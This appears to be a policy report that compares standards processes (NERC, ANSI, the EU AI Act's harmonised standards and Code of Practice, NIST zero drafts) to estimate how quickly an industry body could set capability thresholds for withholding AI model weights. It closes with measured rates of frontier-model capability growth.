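A draft of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) has most requirements state who must do what, under which conditions, and to achieve what result. The earlier cyberattack trigger would fit this format fairly easily. It would require a member developer to withhold the weights if the upper bound reaches 45 percent, so that unskilled gangs can't use the model to take over company networks. Under NERC's rules, only the requirements, the list of who must follow them and the effective dates are mandatory. The standard also describes the evidence that would show compliance, but only as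 guidance. An AI body would probably have to make more of the text binding, including the rules on elicitation.

The posted periods add up to 85 days: 30 for the request, 45 for the first draft and 10 for the final ballot. This is the minimum under the ordinary rules, and it assumes that the first ballot passes and that writing, reading comments and holding meetings take no extra time.

### How long real projects take

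NERC's projects take much longer than 85 days. In a staff review, NERC (2022) reported that after it streamlined its procedure in 2013, some projects finished in under a year. But a standard on how grid operators communicate took from 2007 to 2014, and one on the system's operating limits took from 2015 to 2021.

The staff also measured the scoping phase, from the committee's first look at a request to its permission to start drafting. This took an average of about four months for projects begun in 2016 and nine months for those begun in 2019. Nobody has to agree on exact wording during scoping, but companies can argue that there should be no new rule, or a much narrower one.

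Severe cold caused serious problems for the grid in 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2021 because fuel constraints left power plants unable to produce enough energy. Somebody requested a standard after the 2011 event, but NERC did not develop one until after the 2021 event. Scoping the project took about a year and met "significant resistance". Drafting and balloting then took about eight months.

More recently, in the papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the staff asked the board to adopt three revised standards on June 17, 2026.

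| Standard | What prompted the revision | Approval in successive ballots | Time from prompt to board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event reporting (EOP-004-5) | NERC incident report, November 2020 | 32%, 91% | 67 months |
| Physical security of substations (CIP-014-4) | FERC order, December 2022 | 12%, 47%, 57%, 79%, then a final ballot | 42 months |
| Monitoring inside control networks (CIP-015-2) | FERC order, June 2025 | 84%, then 87% in the final ballot | 12 months |

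The event-reporting standard is the most relevant to capability thresholds, because the project had to revise a threshold that no longer fitted the technology. Companies must report a sudden loss of generation above a certain size. The old rule set sizes that suited conventional power plants. Solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to alternating current, and a disturbance can make many of them cut out at once. Several such losses were serious enough for NERC to investigate but too small for the rule to require a report. Until a new rule takes effect, NERC has to rely on voluntary reports, which arrive much later.

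NERC identified the problem in November 2020 and started the project in May 2023. The first ballot failed that September. After another round of comments in early 2024, the second ballot did not open until November 2025, and the project ended in March 2026. The draft was open for comment for about 145 of the project's 1,045 days, so shortening the comment periods would have saved little time. Some of the delay may reflect the project's priority rather than disagreement.

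Voters resisted the physical security standard more. After attacks on electrical substations, FERC asked NERC whether its existing rule was adequate. NERC found that companies were using inconsistent methods to decide which substations were critical. The first attempt at a common method won 12 percent approval. Approval reached 79 percent on the fourth ballot, and the ballots were an average of seven and a half months apart.

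One remaining dispute was over the word "Fault", meaning the electrical failure that companies must simulate. Some commenters wanted the standard to specify a three-phase fault, which is usually the most severe kind. The drafters replied that other kinds can sometimes be worse, and allowed each company to justify its choice. This is reasonable engineering, but it leaves some of the discretion that the project was meant to reduce. Drafters of an AI standard could easily do the same with elicitation by letting each developer justify its own methods.

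The network monitoring standard went much faster. FERC had specified the gap it wanted closed and set a deadline of September 1, 2026. When NERC asked what a term in the order covered, FERC answered in less than a month. The drafters only had to extend an existing rule to two more kinds of equipment, and voters approved their first draft. Even so, more than three months passed between the final ballot and the board meeting.

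These cases suggest that the time needed to write a standard depends mainly on how much disagreement remains among voters when drafting begins. Three projects can't prove this, and the fastest was also the narrowest. But it would explain why NERC's later efforts to shorten the comment periods achieved so little.

### When balloting fails to produce a required standard

FERC can order NERC to write a standard, but it can't make the ballot pool vote for one. In 2010 FERC told NERC to deal with this problem, and NERC added Section 321 to its rules, which then went unused for more than a decade. Under that section, the board can take special steps to complete and approve a standard that a regulator has ordered if the usual procedure fails to produce one.

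In 2024 the board used it twice. The first case concerned inverters, and the risk was well known by then. In August 2016, during a wildfire in southern California, solar plants producing about 1,200 megawatts stopped supplying power after faults on the grid. NERC investigated further disturbances in Texas in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 FERC ordered new standards for these plants, including rules to keep them running through brief disturbances. The ballot process still did not produce the required standard, so the board stepped in, eight years after the California event. The second case, again about cold weather, concerned stricter requirements for generators.

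NERC attributes both interventions to its process failing to produce consensus on "critical reliability risks". In *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, Mark Henry, the chief engineer of NERC's regional body for Texas, also links the reform effort to these two projects. One could instead argue that Section 321 worked as intended, since it let NERC respond to FERC's orders without abolishing the vote. Still, the board needed this backstop twice in a year after not using it for more than a decade, which suggests that the disputes or the voters have changed.

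An AI body would face a similar problem if developers of open models could block a threshold. A rule like Section 321 would help only if the body had a supervisor that could order a standard, as FERC can. Without one, the body's own board would have to recognize the danger and overrule the members, who might well have appointed that board.

### What the 2023 changes saved

NERC had begun to revise its procedure before those two failures. In February 2022 its board asked its staff for changes that would help NERC address urgent risks faster, and FERC approved a set of them in November 2023.

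The most symbolic change was that NERC gave up its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies and sets procedural rules for them. NERC's staff argued that ANSI's rules suited voluntary standards better than mandatory ones that had to satisfy a regulator. FERC had never required the accreditation, and as early as 2006 it was concerned about how long an ANSI-style process might take. Leaving gave NERC more legal flexibility but did not greatly change ordinary projects, because NERC kept most of its ANSI-style voting system and the 45-day first comment period.

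The changes also let NERC shorten comment periods after the first, when there should be less left to discuss. A drafting team could skip the final ballot if the previous one had reached 85 percent approval and the text would not change. A new Section 322 let the board direct the development of a standard on an urgent risk without waiting for a regulator's order.

FERC asked for evidence that the 2023 revisions had worked. *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) estimated that shorter comment periods had saved 45 days across all of NERC's projects, about 5.5 percent of the time spent on such periods. Skipping a final ballot had saved another 10 days on one cybersecurity project. The board had not used Section 322.

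One of the changes may have slowed the process. NERC's staff wanted requests that industry experts had already reviewed to go through the quicker, informal comment period. Stakeholders did not support an earlier proposal to require this, so the final rule only clarified that the Standards Committee would decide. Before the change, the committee chose the slower, formal period for about 19 percent of the requests that staff had recommended for informal comment, and afterwards it did so for 83 percent. NERC estimates that it missed about 105 working days of potential savings as a result, more than twice what the shorter comment periods had saved.

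This evidence is limited because many projects take longer than the 18 months NERC had to study, and the 83 percent may represent only a handful of requests. Projects with regulatory deadlines could already get waivers to shorten their comment periods, so the new rules changed less for them. But NERC itself concluded that the improvements were too small to meet its board's goals. An AI body should probably expect similarly small improvements if it lets a committee use a faster route without limiting when the committee can refuse to.

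### The second reform

In February 2025 the board created a task force to redesign the process. Most of its members came from power companies and grid operators. It also included two trustees and a non-voting representative from FERC. In July it published a diagnosis and a range of options.

The task force described the cycle of comments, revisions and ballots as "Lather, Rinse, Repeat". Drafting teams spent much of their time answering comments rather than resolving the underlying disagreement. Voters read each draft "through a compliance lens", looking for wording that might later put their company in violation, and often voted no for that reason. Volunteers also left during long projects, and replacing one through a public nomination could take two or three months. Participation in voting had also been falling.

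The options for voting ranged from adjusting the current system to abolishing the vote, in which case NERC would take public comments and let its board decide. Another option was to replace the large, open ballot pool with a standing body of two representatives from each of 11 sectors. For standards ordered by a regulator, that body's vote might be only advisory.

Many respondents to the task force's survey wanted to keep the vote and the two-thirds threshold. They also strongly supported multiple rounds of balloting as a way to refine a standard, although the task force considered them one of the main problems. The physical-security project is consistent with both views. Its approval rose from 12 to 79 percent over four rounds, but the totals don't show whether the drafters improved the standard or removed whatever companies found inconvenient.

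NERC's board accepted the task force's final recommendations on February 12, 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, lists a twice-yearly process for prioritizing projects, pools of outside experts, simpler balloting and expedited tracks for urgent work. A technical committee would check early whether the risk behind each request was real and needed a standard. In *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*, Curry writes that the ballot would be used to confirm consensus rather than to find out whether it exists.

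A term sheet, written after the request and before the draft, would briefly state the risk and the outcome the standard should achieve. Drafters could then settle the purpose before anyone argued about the wording. A new subcommittee would replace the Standards Committee and could pause or drop a project at any stage. NERC is also exploring an AI tool that would write a first draft, or "version zero", of a standard. This would save some drafting time, but the main difficulty in the slow projects above was revising a draft into one that voters would accept.

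Twice-yearly intake also delays requests by an average of three months if they arrive evenly through the year. That delay may be acceptable for most grid risks, especially with a separate track for urgent ones. For AI, the urgent track might handle most of the important requests, leaving the ordinary track with little purpose.

NERC seems to have dropped the plan for a smaller standing ballot body. Curry writes that the ballot pool will shrink to around 24 members, but the draft rules that NERC described to its board in June 2026 keep the existing ballot body. The draft rules merge some classes of voters, including large and small electricity users, and create a broader public-interest class.

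These rules are not yet in force. NERC took informal comments on a first draft from May 18 to June 17, 2026, and planned a formal comment period and ballot beginning in late summer. It expected to bring the full package to the board in spring 2027, after which FERC must also approve it. On that schedule, the 2023 rules still applied in December 2026, and the reform will have taken more than two years. This is partly because NERC needs a two-thirds vote of the ballot body to change its standards manual, so the voters have to approve any reduction in their own power.

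### Objections to going faster

According to Curry, utilities worry most that NERC will produce standards faster but then have to revise them because they are poor. They also worry that merging classes of voters will reduce individual participation, and that earlier reviews and shorter deadlines will put more pressure on their experts. The trade publication RTO Insider described the response to the final recommendations as mostly positive, though stakeholders thought the recommendations needed more development to ensure a fair process. In its earlier comments on the July options, the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, had supported the twice-yearly review and the term sheets, but only with specific changes (APPA, 2025).

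WIRAB (2026), which advises on grid reliability for western states and provinces, supported modernization but warned that "procedural efficiency is not itself a reliability outcome". It wanted NERC to judge the reform by both whether the resulting standards work and how quickly they arrive. It also asked NERC to limit its use of expedited tracks, because short deadlines are hardest on regions with unusual or complex systems, which need more time to work out how a rule would affect them.

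To address concerns about quality, NERC wants objections raised earlier, through workshops and informal polls, when drafters can still change direction easily. On participation, it has kept the vote and says it wants to enhance stakeholder feedback, not replace it. It also planned to allow about 60 days for comments on the new rules, instead of the required 45. These are sensible responses, but they partly rely on companies raising their real objections early. A company that expects to benefit from delay would do better to save its objections for the ballot.

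WIRAB's argument applies fairly well to AI, since a small developer with an unusual model might need more time than a large one to find out how a proposed test would affect it. But WIRAB's preferred measure, whether the standards work, is harder to apply to thresholds for withholding weights, because the body could learn that a threshold was too high only after someone had published a dangerous model.

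### A faster project, prompted by data centers

NERC is also trying to move quickly under its existing rules, partly because of AI. Data centers and cryptocurrency mines can suddenly stop drawing power when the voltage dips, which may destabilize the surrounding grid. NERC had analyzed such events since 2022, and in March 2026 it announced a plan to file the first binding standards by the end of the year. It started the project on March 16, so the work would take less than ten months if NERC kept to that plan.

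NERC made the schedule feasible largely by limiting the first set of standards. As of June, the drafters were considering basic requirements for sharing data, studying new connections, testing equipment and communicating with grid operators. A later phase would cover harder technical matters, including how large a disturbance a data center must withstand without disconnecting. A separate advisory group brought in experts from the companies that would have to follow the rules for the first time.

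In the meantime, NERC used an alert, which is faster than a standard and doesn't need a ballot. The board approved the alert on April 16, and NERC issued it on May 4, urging grid companies to take seven actions and giving them until August 3 to report back. The alert doesn't have the force of a standard. An AI body could use a similar alert to ask members to hold back certain weights while it drafted a rule. Members with the most to gain from publishing would be the least likely to comply, but the alert would make it harder for them to claim they didn't know about the danger.

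NERC also keeps the criteria for who must follow its standards separate from the standards themselves. Its draft criteria would cover sites with at least 20 megawatts of computing load that connect to the grid at 60 kilovolts or more. These criteria are in NERC's general rules, which it can change without a ballot, after public comment and with the approval of its board and FERC. An AI body could set a compute threshold for testing in the same way. Setting the test score that counts as dangerous without a ballot would be more controversial, because that score determines who can publish model weights.

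### What carries over to model weights

Members of an AI body would also struggle to agree. Developers would read a draft threshold with their next release in mind, as utilities read a draft standard with their next audit in mind. Cutting a comment period from 45 days to 15 would help little if developers then spent a year arguing over whether open models needed a rule at all. An AI body could borrow the term sheet and use it to agree on which harm to prevent before anyone knows which models would fail the test. It would also need something like Sections 321 and 322, with a deadline after which the board could act without the members' consent.

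NERC's slowness is easier to tolerate than an AI body's would be, because grid equipment lasts for decades. A cold-weather standard that arrives ten years late will still apply to many of the plants that caused the original problem, and their owners can modify them. Freezing weather also threatens equipment in much the same way from year to year. An AI test could be obsolete by the time it became binding, and a late rule could not undo the release of a model's weights.

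NERC can also learn from failures in a way that an AI body can't safely copy. The disturbances of 2016, 2021 and 2022 gave engineers measurements of how inverters behave, and the grid continued to operate afterwards. Those measurements greatly strengthened the case for a rule. With open weights, the body would have to persuade members to act on test results and forecasts, before it had evidence from any comparable accident. Agreement would therefore be harder to reach than it was for NERC, and the body would have less time.

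Finally, NERC could leave the most difficult technical question about data centers to a second phase because grid companies can still add equipment and change their operations later. An AI body could postpone reporting formats, audits and perhaps penalties, but not the cut-off, because members would remain free to publish weights until it had chosen at least a temporary one.

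## Consensus under ANSI rules, and Europe's attempts to write AI standards

NERC gave up its ANSI accreditation, but many other US standards bodies keep theirs. An AI body might want accreditation too, to help show regulators and critics that its members had not written a threshold to suit themselves. Europe has tried two ways of writing rules for AI. A small group of appointed experts finished a code in under a year, while a consensus committee took more than three years to get its first standard into force.

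### What ANSI requires

ANSI recognizes standards written by accredited bodies as American National Standards if those bodies follow its procedure. Its Essential Requirements sets out the minimum procedural requirements (ANSI, 2025). The January 2025 edition still applied a year later, when ANSI gave accredited bodies until March 9 to confirm that they complied with it (ANSI, 2026).

Under these rules, anyone with a "direct and material interest" in a standard has the right to state a position, have the body consider it, and appeal. The other steps are meant to help people exercise that right.

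| Step | What it protects against | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to everyone affected | A closed group writing rules for others | No fixed period, but more people to answer |
| Public notice of a new project | Outsiders hearing of it too late, or two standards that conflict | 30 days, or about five months if someone claims a conflict |
| Public comment on the draft | Mistakes the drafters missed | 30 to 60 days, repeated after each substantive change |
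| Written answers to objections | Drafters ignoring their critics | No limit |
| Appeals | The body breaking its own rules | No fixed limit |
| Periodic review | Obsolete standards staying in force | A review at least every five years |

After the body announces a project, outsiders have 30 days to respond. If someone claims that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing or planned American National Standard, the body and the objector must hold a meeting of the affected groups within 90 days. The body then has up to 30 days to report on the meeting, and it can release a draft for comment only after it reports. The meeting's outcome isn't binding, so an objector can delay a project but can't stop it.

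The public comment period lasts 30 days for short changes that ANSI can print in full, 45 days for drafts that readers can get electronically, and 60 days otherwise. The consensus body, the group whose vote approves the standard, can vote during this period. For example, ANSI considers a vote sufficient if a majority of the group takes part and two-thirds of those voting approve. Separate rules limit how much of the group any one interest can make up.

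Answering objections in writing probably takes the most time. The body must try to resolve every objection and tell each objector what it decided and why. It reports unresolved objections to the voters, who can then change their votes. Any substantive change to the text requires another comment period, which can produce new objections. Commenters can now use AI to write long, detailed objections with very little effort, although the body could also use AI to help answer them.

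If nobody objects, the fixed periods total 75 days, with 30 for the notice and 45 for comments and voting together. One claim of conflict and one substantive revision would bring the total to about 240 days, not counting drafting time.

Appeals mainly concern procedure, including whether a technical issue got a fair hearing. A body doesn't have to hear appeals about whether its technical answer was right. It must finish hearing appeals before it submits final evidence of consensus to ANSI, and the losing side can then appeal to ANSI. People can also appeal a failure to act at any time. This right could be useful for capability thresholds, because a biosecurity group could challenge a body that left an obsolete test in place.

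ANSI sets no overall deadline, so the time a standard takes depends on the body writing it. IEEE, an accredited engineering association, authorizes a project for up to four years before it needs an extension. ISO and IEC, whose joint committee writes international AI standards, take a text through a proposal, a working draft, a committee draft and an enquiry draft. National bodies vote on the enquiry draft for 12 weeks, and an eight-week vote on a final draft may follow. Committees can aim for 18, 24 or 36 months, and a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to ISO's general guidance.

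ANSI's rules bar accredited bodies from making voting conditional on membership in any organization, so a club in which only member developers voted on thresholds would not qualify for accreditation. Hospitals that run open models and developers outside the club could also ask for a place in the consensus body.

The other problem is secrecy. Publishing the tasks in a biological weapons test for 45 days would let developers train on them and might help attackers. The body could ballot a description of the test and the cut-off while keeping the tasks confidential, but commenters would have to judge the cut-off without seeing the tasks.

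### Europe's standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets broad duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Standards bodies supply the technical detail. A company can ignore the standards and interpret the law for itself. But if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls such standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

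The Commission requested this work in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since 2021. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards were due by August 2025 but would not be ready until 2026.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the number and complexity of the standards, a tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources. JTC 21, one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardization, also had to build consensus among its members. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so the drafters couldn't adapt an earlier text.

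The delays were long even for single documents. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the project record for a cybersecurity standard, shows that the draft was due to go out for public enquiry on August 27, 2025, but went out on May 7, 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's entry for another draft, gives a start date of April 9, 2024. That draft also reached enquiry in May 2026, about 25 months later.

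By October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had decided to change the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see them only for information and final comments. A draft that passed its public enquiry would skip the usual formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

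Postponing comments saves time because the drafters don't have to reopen the text. That is reasonable for a standard on record-keeping, where companies can tolerate a clumsy requirement for a year or two. An AI body could not safely postpone comments on a weights threshold. If a commenter showed during the enquiry that the threshold was too high, members could publish dangerous models before the next version lowered it.

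The EU also postponed the legal deadline. In 2025 the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed in July 2026. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), it gave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems another 16 months, until December 2, 2027, and providers of other high-risk systems until August 2028.

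JTC 21 produced its first standard under the Act, EN 18286, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management framework covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The Commission reviewed and cited the text, which became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

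EN 18286 took about nine months to go from enquiry to publication, and the Commission took another two and a half months to review and cite it. If the drafts that entered enquiry in May 2026 take as long, CEN and CENELEC will publish them around February 2027, and companies will be able to rely on them that spring. That would be a few months after the accelerated target and about a year and a half after the original date.

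### A code written in nine months

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The EU provided for a code of practice instead of waiting for standards, and developers could sign it to show how they would comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models.

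About a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, but they did not vote on the text. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they commented through an online survey, working groups and workshops for model providers. The chairs then decided what to change. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs say they were appointed nine months before finishing. The legal news service Lexis+ gives May 2, 2025 as the due date, so the final version of July 10 was about ten weeks late.

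A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework that divides each serious risk into tiers. Georgetown University's CSET says the tiers must be measurable, based on what the model can do, and defined before the developer needs them. The developer also estimates when its models might pass the highest tier, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

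Before releasing a model, the developer assesses it against the tiers, taking its safeguards into account. It must also allow a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* describes. Under Commitment 4, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed. Before placing the model on the market, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

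The developer sets the level of acceptable risk. CSET thinks it is critical to set the tiers in advance, so that a developer can't become more tolerant of risk just before a release it wants to make. This constrains each developer but does not give them all the same threshold. In the earlier cyberattack example, a test on 50 simulated networks gave a model an upper bound of 54 percent. Suppose three developers each had a model with this result and had set their limits at 40, 50 and 60 percent. The first two would withhold the weights, but the third could publish them.

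Each developer must assess its own framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt that it is adequate, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating reviews of the Code itself, which the Commission has said to expect at least every two years. A developer could therefore change its cut-offs more than once before anyone revised the rules for setting them.

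### Speed, precision and acceptance

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles the text | JTC 21 and 34 national standards bodies | Appointed chairs and vice-chairs |
| Time taken | 41 months from the request to the first standard in force | About nine months |
| Level of acceptable risk | Left to each provider in the risk management draft | Left to each developer |
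| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption |

The Code was much faster to produce, but it isn't clearly more precise. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the final text, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzed how to interpret a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It found that the measure requiring developers to define and allocate four kinds of responsibility most needed clarification, and added a detailed checklist. A formal vote might have exposed some of these ambiguities earlier, although voters can also ask for vague wording because it gives them more freedom.

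Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, then the best-known US publisher of open weights, refused to sign in July 2025, which is a serious gap for a rule on weights. Signing also brings a weaker legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. Developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but they get no presumption of conformity, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

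The law still applies to companies that stay out. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). An industry body without a supervisor would have no similar law to rely on if a developer rejected its code.

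A body can follow a long consensus procedure and still face doubts about who wrote its rules. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and, in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), welcomed its approval. But the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory questioned the transparency of the process and the diversity of JTC 21's experts, and took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27.

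### Did leaving the level open make the Code faster?

One explanation for the Code's speed is that its chairs told developers to decide the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, for themselves, so companies with different views could sign the same text. NERC's record makes this plausible, since its voters resisted a common method for identifying critical substations through three failed ballots.

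But JTC 21 left the level open too. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), its draft risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels." The draft covers how to establish and update those criteria, estimate risk and test a system. It still took 25 months to reach enquiry. EN 18286, on quality management, was also late, though it had no danger threshold to argue over. Leaving the level to companies is therefore not enough to make a procedure fast.

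The way the chairs worked probably explains more. They could settle a disputed sentence themselves, while JTC 21 had to find wording that a large committee and then the national bodies would accept. The chairs' task was also easier in some respects, because their safety chapter covered a small number of developers, several of which already had safety frameworks to borrow from. JTC 21 was writing for thousands of companies in very different industries, and its standards would carry more legal weight. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

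Leaving the threshold level open may have helped more with getting the Code accepted than with drafting it. Nine experts could have agreed on a provisional cut-off for a cyber test in a few weeks, but developers whose release plans would have taken them past it would then have had a strong reason not to sign. If so, an AI body could produce a text quickly by copying the Code's drafting method, but it would still need a way to bind members who disliked the threshold.

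### NIST's zero drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to speed up the consensus process without replacing it. According to Jesse Dunietz in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, people involved in AI standards repeatedly told NIST that they wanted standards on some topics as soon as possible, and that they wanted a very wide range of people to help write them. In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to reconcile these demands.

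NIST collects views on a topic and turns them into a "zero draft", a preliminary text that is as thorough as possible. It then gives the text to a standards body, which puts it through its normal procedure. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) says the aim is to help such bodies reach consensus more quickly. The zero draft isn't itself a standard, which NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), following ISO, defines as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body."

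NIST chose two initial topics: the documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released the documentation text first, in July 2026. This was 16 months after the project began. NIST took comments until September 16 and described the next revision as "possibly final".

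No standard has yet come out of the project, so it's too early to measure whether zero drafts shorten the later stages. They could help a committee like JTC 21, which had no earlier text for some of its requirements. They would help less where companies understand a draft but delay it because they don't want to be bound by it. The draft on testing would be the more useful one for capability thresholds, because it could give developers a common vocabulary for describing tests. NIST published a detailed outline on that topic and asked for comments before writing the draft.

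## How far capabilities move while a standard is being written

NIST took 16 months to publish a preliminary text on documentation, and following it is voluntary. While an industry body wrote a capability threshold, the models it meant to govern would keep improving. Several groups now measure how quickly models improve, so it is possible to estimate how much the best ones will improve between the first request for a rule and the day it becomes binding.

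### Measured rates of progress

The most widely used measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task duration, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. In its original data, METR (2026) found that the 50 percent horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

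Progress has since sped up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to cyberattack tasks, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI made that estimate in February, three months after estimating 8 months. From METR's results on software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety firm that tested models alongside ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyberattacks since 2024.

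AISI gives each model 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The token limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether their results marked a lasting change.

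The doubling times, which matter more than the horizons for planning a timetable, also seem more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

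### Progress during a procedure

If the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every *D* months and a procedure takes *T* months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) before the rule takes effect. With a doubling time of 4 months, it doubles six times during a two-year procedure, a 64-fold increase.

| Doubling time | 24-month procedure | 12-month procedure | 3-month procedure |
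|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 19 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 34 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 4.2 months (METR's software tasks) | 53 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 months (the same, with Mythos Preview) | 64 | 8 | 1.7 |

A faster body would have an easier forecasting problem as well as less progress to allow for. The estimates for a three-month procedure hardly differ, so its drafters can largely ignore the dispute about the doubling time. If the procedure takes two years, drafters would have to choose a test without knowing whether it will be used on models that handle tasks 8 or 64 times as long as today's models can.

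The true doubling time may now be below 4 months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses an index of benchmark scores rather than task length. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

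Nobody has shown that growth in task length speeds up in proportion to this index. If it did, a speed-up of 1.4 would cut the doubling time from 4.2 months to 3, and task length at the frontier would grow 16-fold during a 12-month procedure. A speed-up of 1.9 would cut the doubling time to 2.2 months, and task length would grow about 43-fold. Both growth estimates are probably too high, since the 4.2-month figure already includes some of the faster period. It seems sensible for a body to plan on a doubling time of 4 months and check whether its procedure would still work at 2.

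The doubling time could also shrink while a procedure is under way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that to double the overall pace of progress, AI must be multiplying researchers' work by perhaps ten, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. Better models would speed up the research further, although each new improvement gets harder to find. If the doubling time fell steadily from 4 months to 2 over a 12-month procedure, the frontier would move about 18-fold, compared with 8-fold at a constant 4 months.

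Test design doesn't seem to be speeding up in the same way. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, a body would still need scarce human experts to replace its tests, while AI helps developers build the models that make those tests obsolete.

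### What a doubling means for danger

A model whose horizon doubles can complete tasks twice as long with the same reliability, but that doesn't make it twice as dangerous. Danger probably rises in steps. A gang without hackers has little use for a model until it can finish an intrusion and so replace the expert they lack. Several doublings might add almost no danger before the one that lets the model finish.

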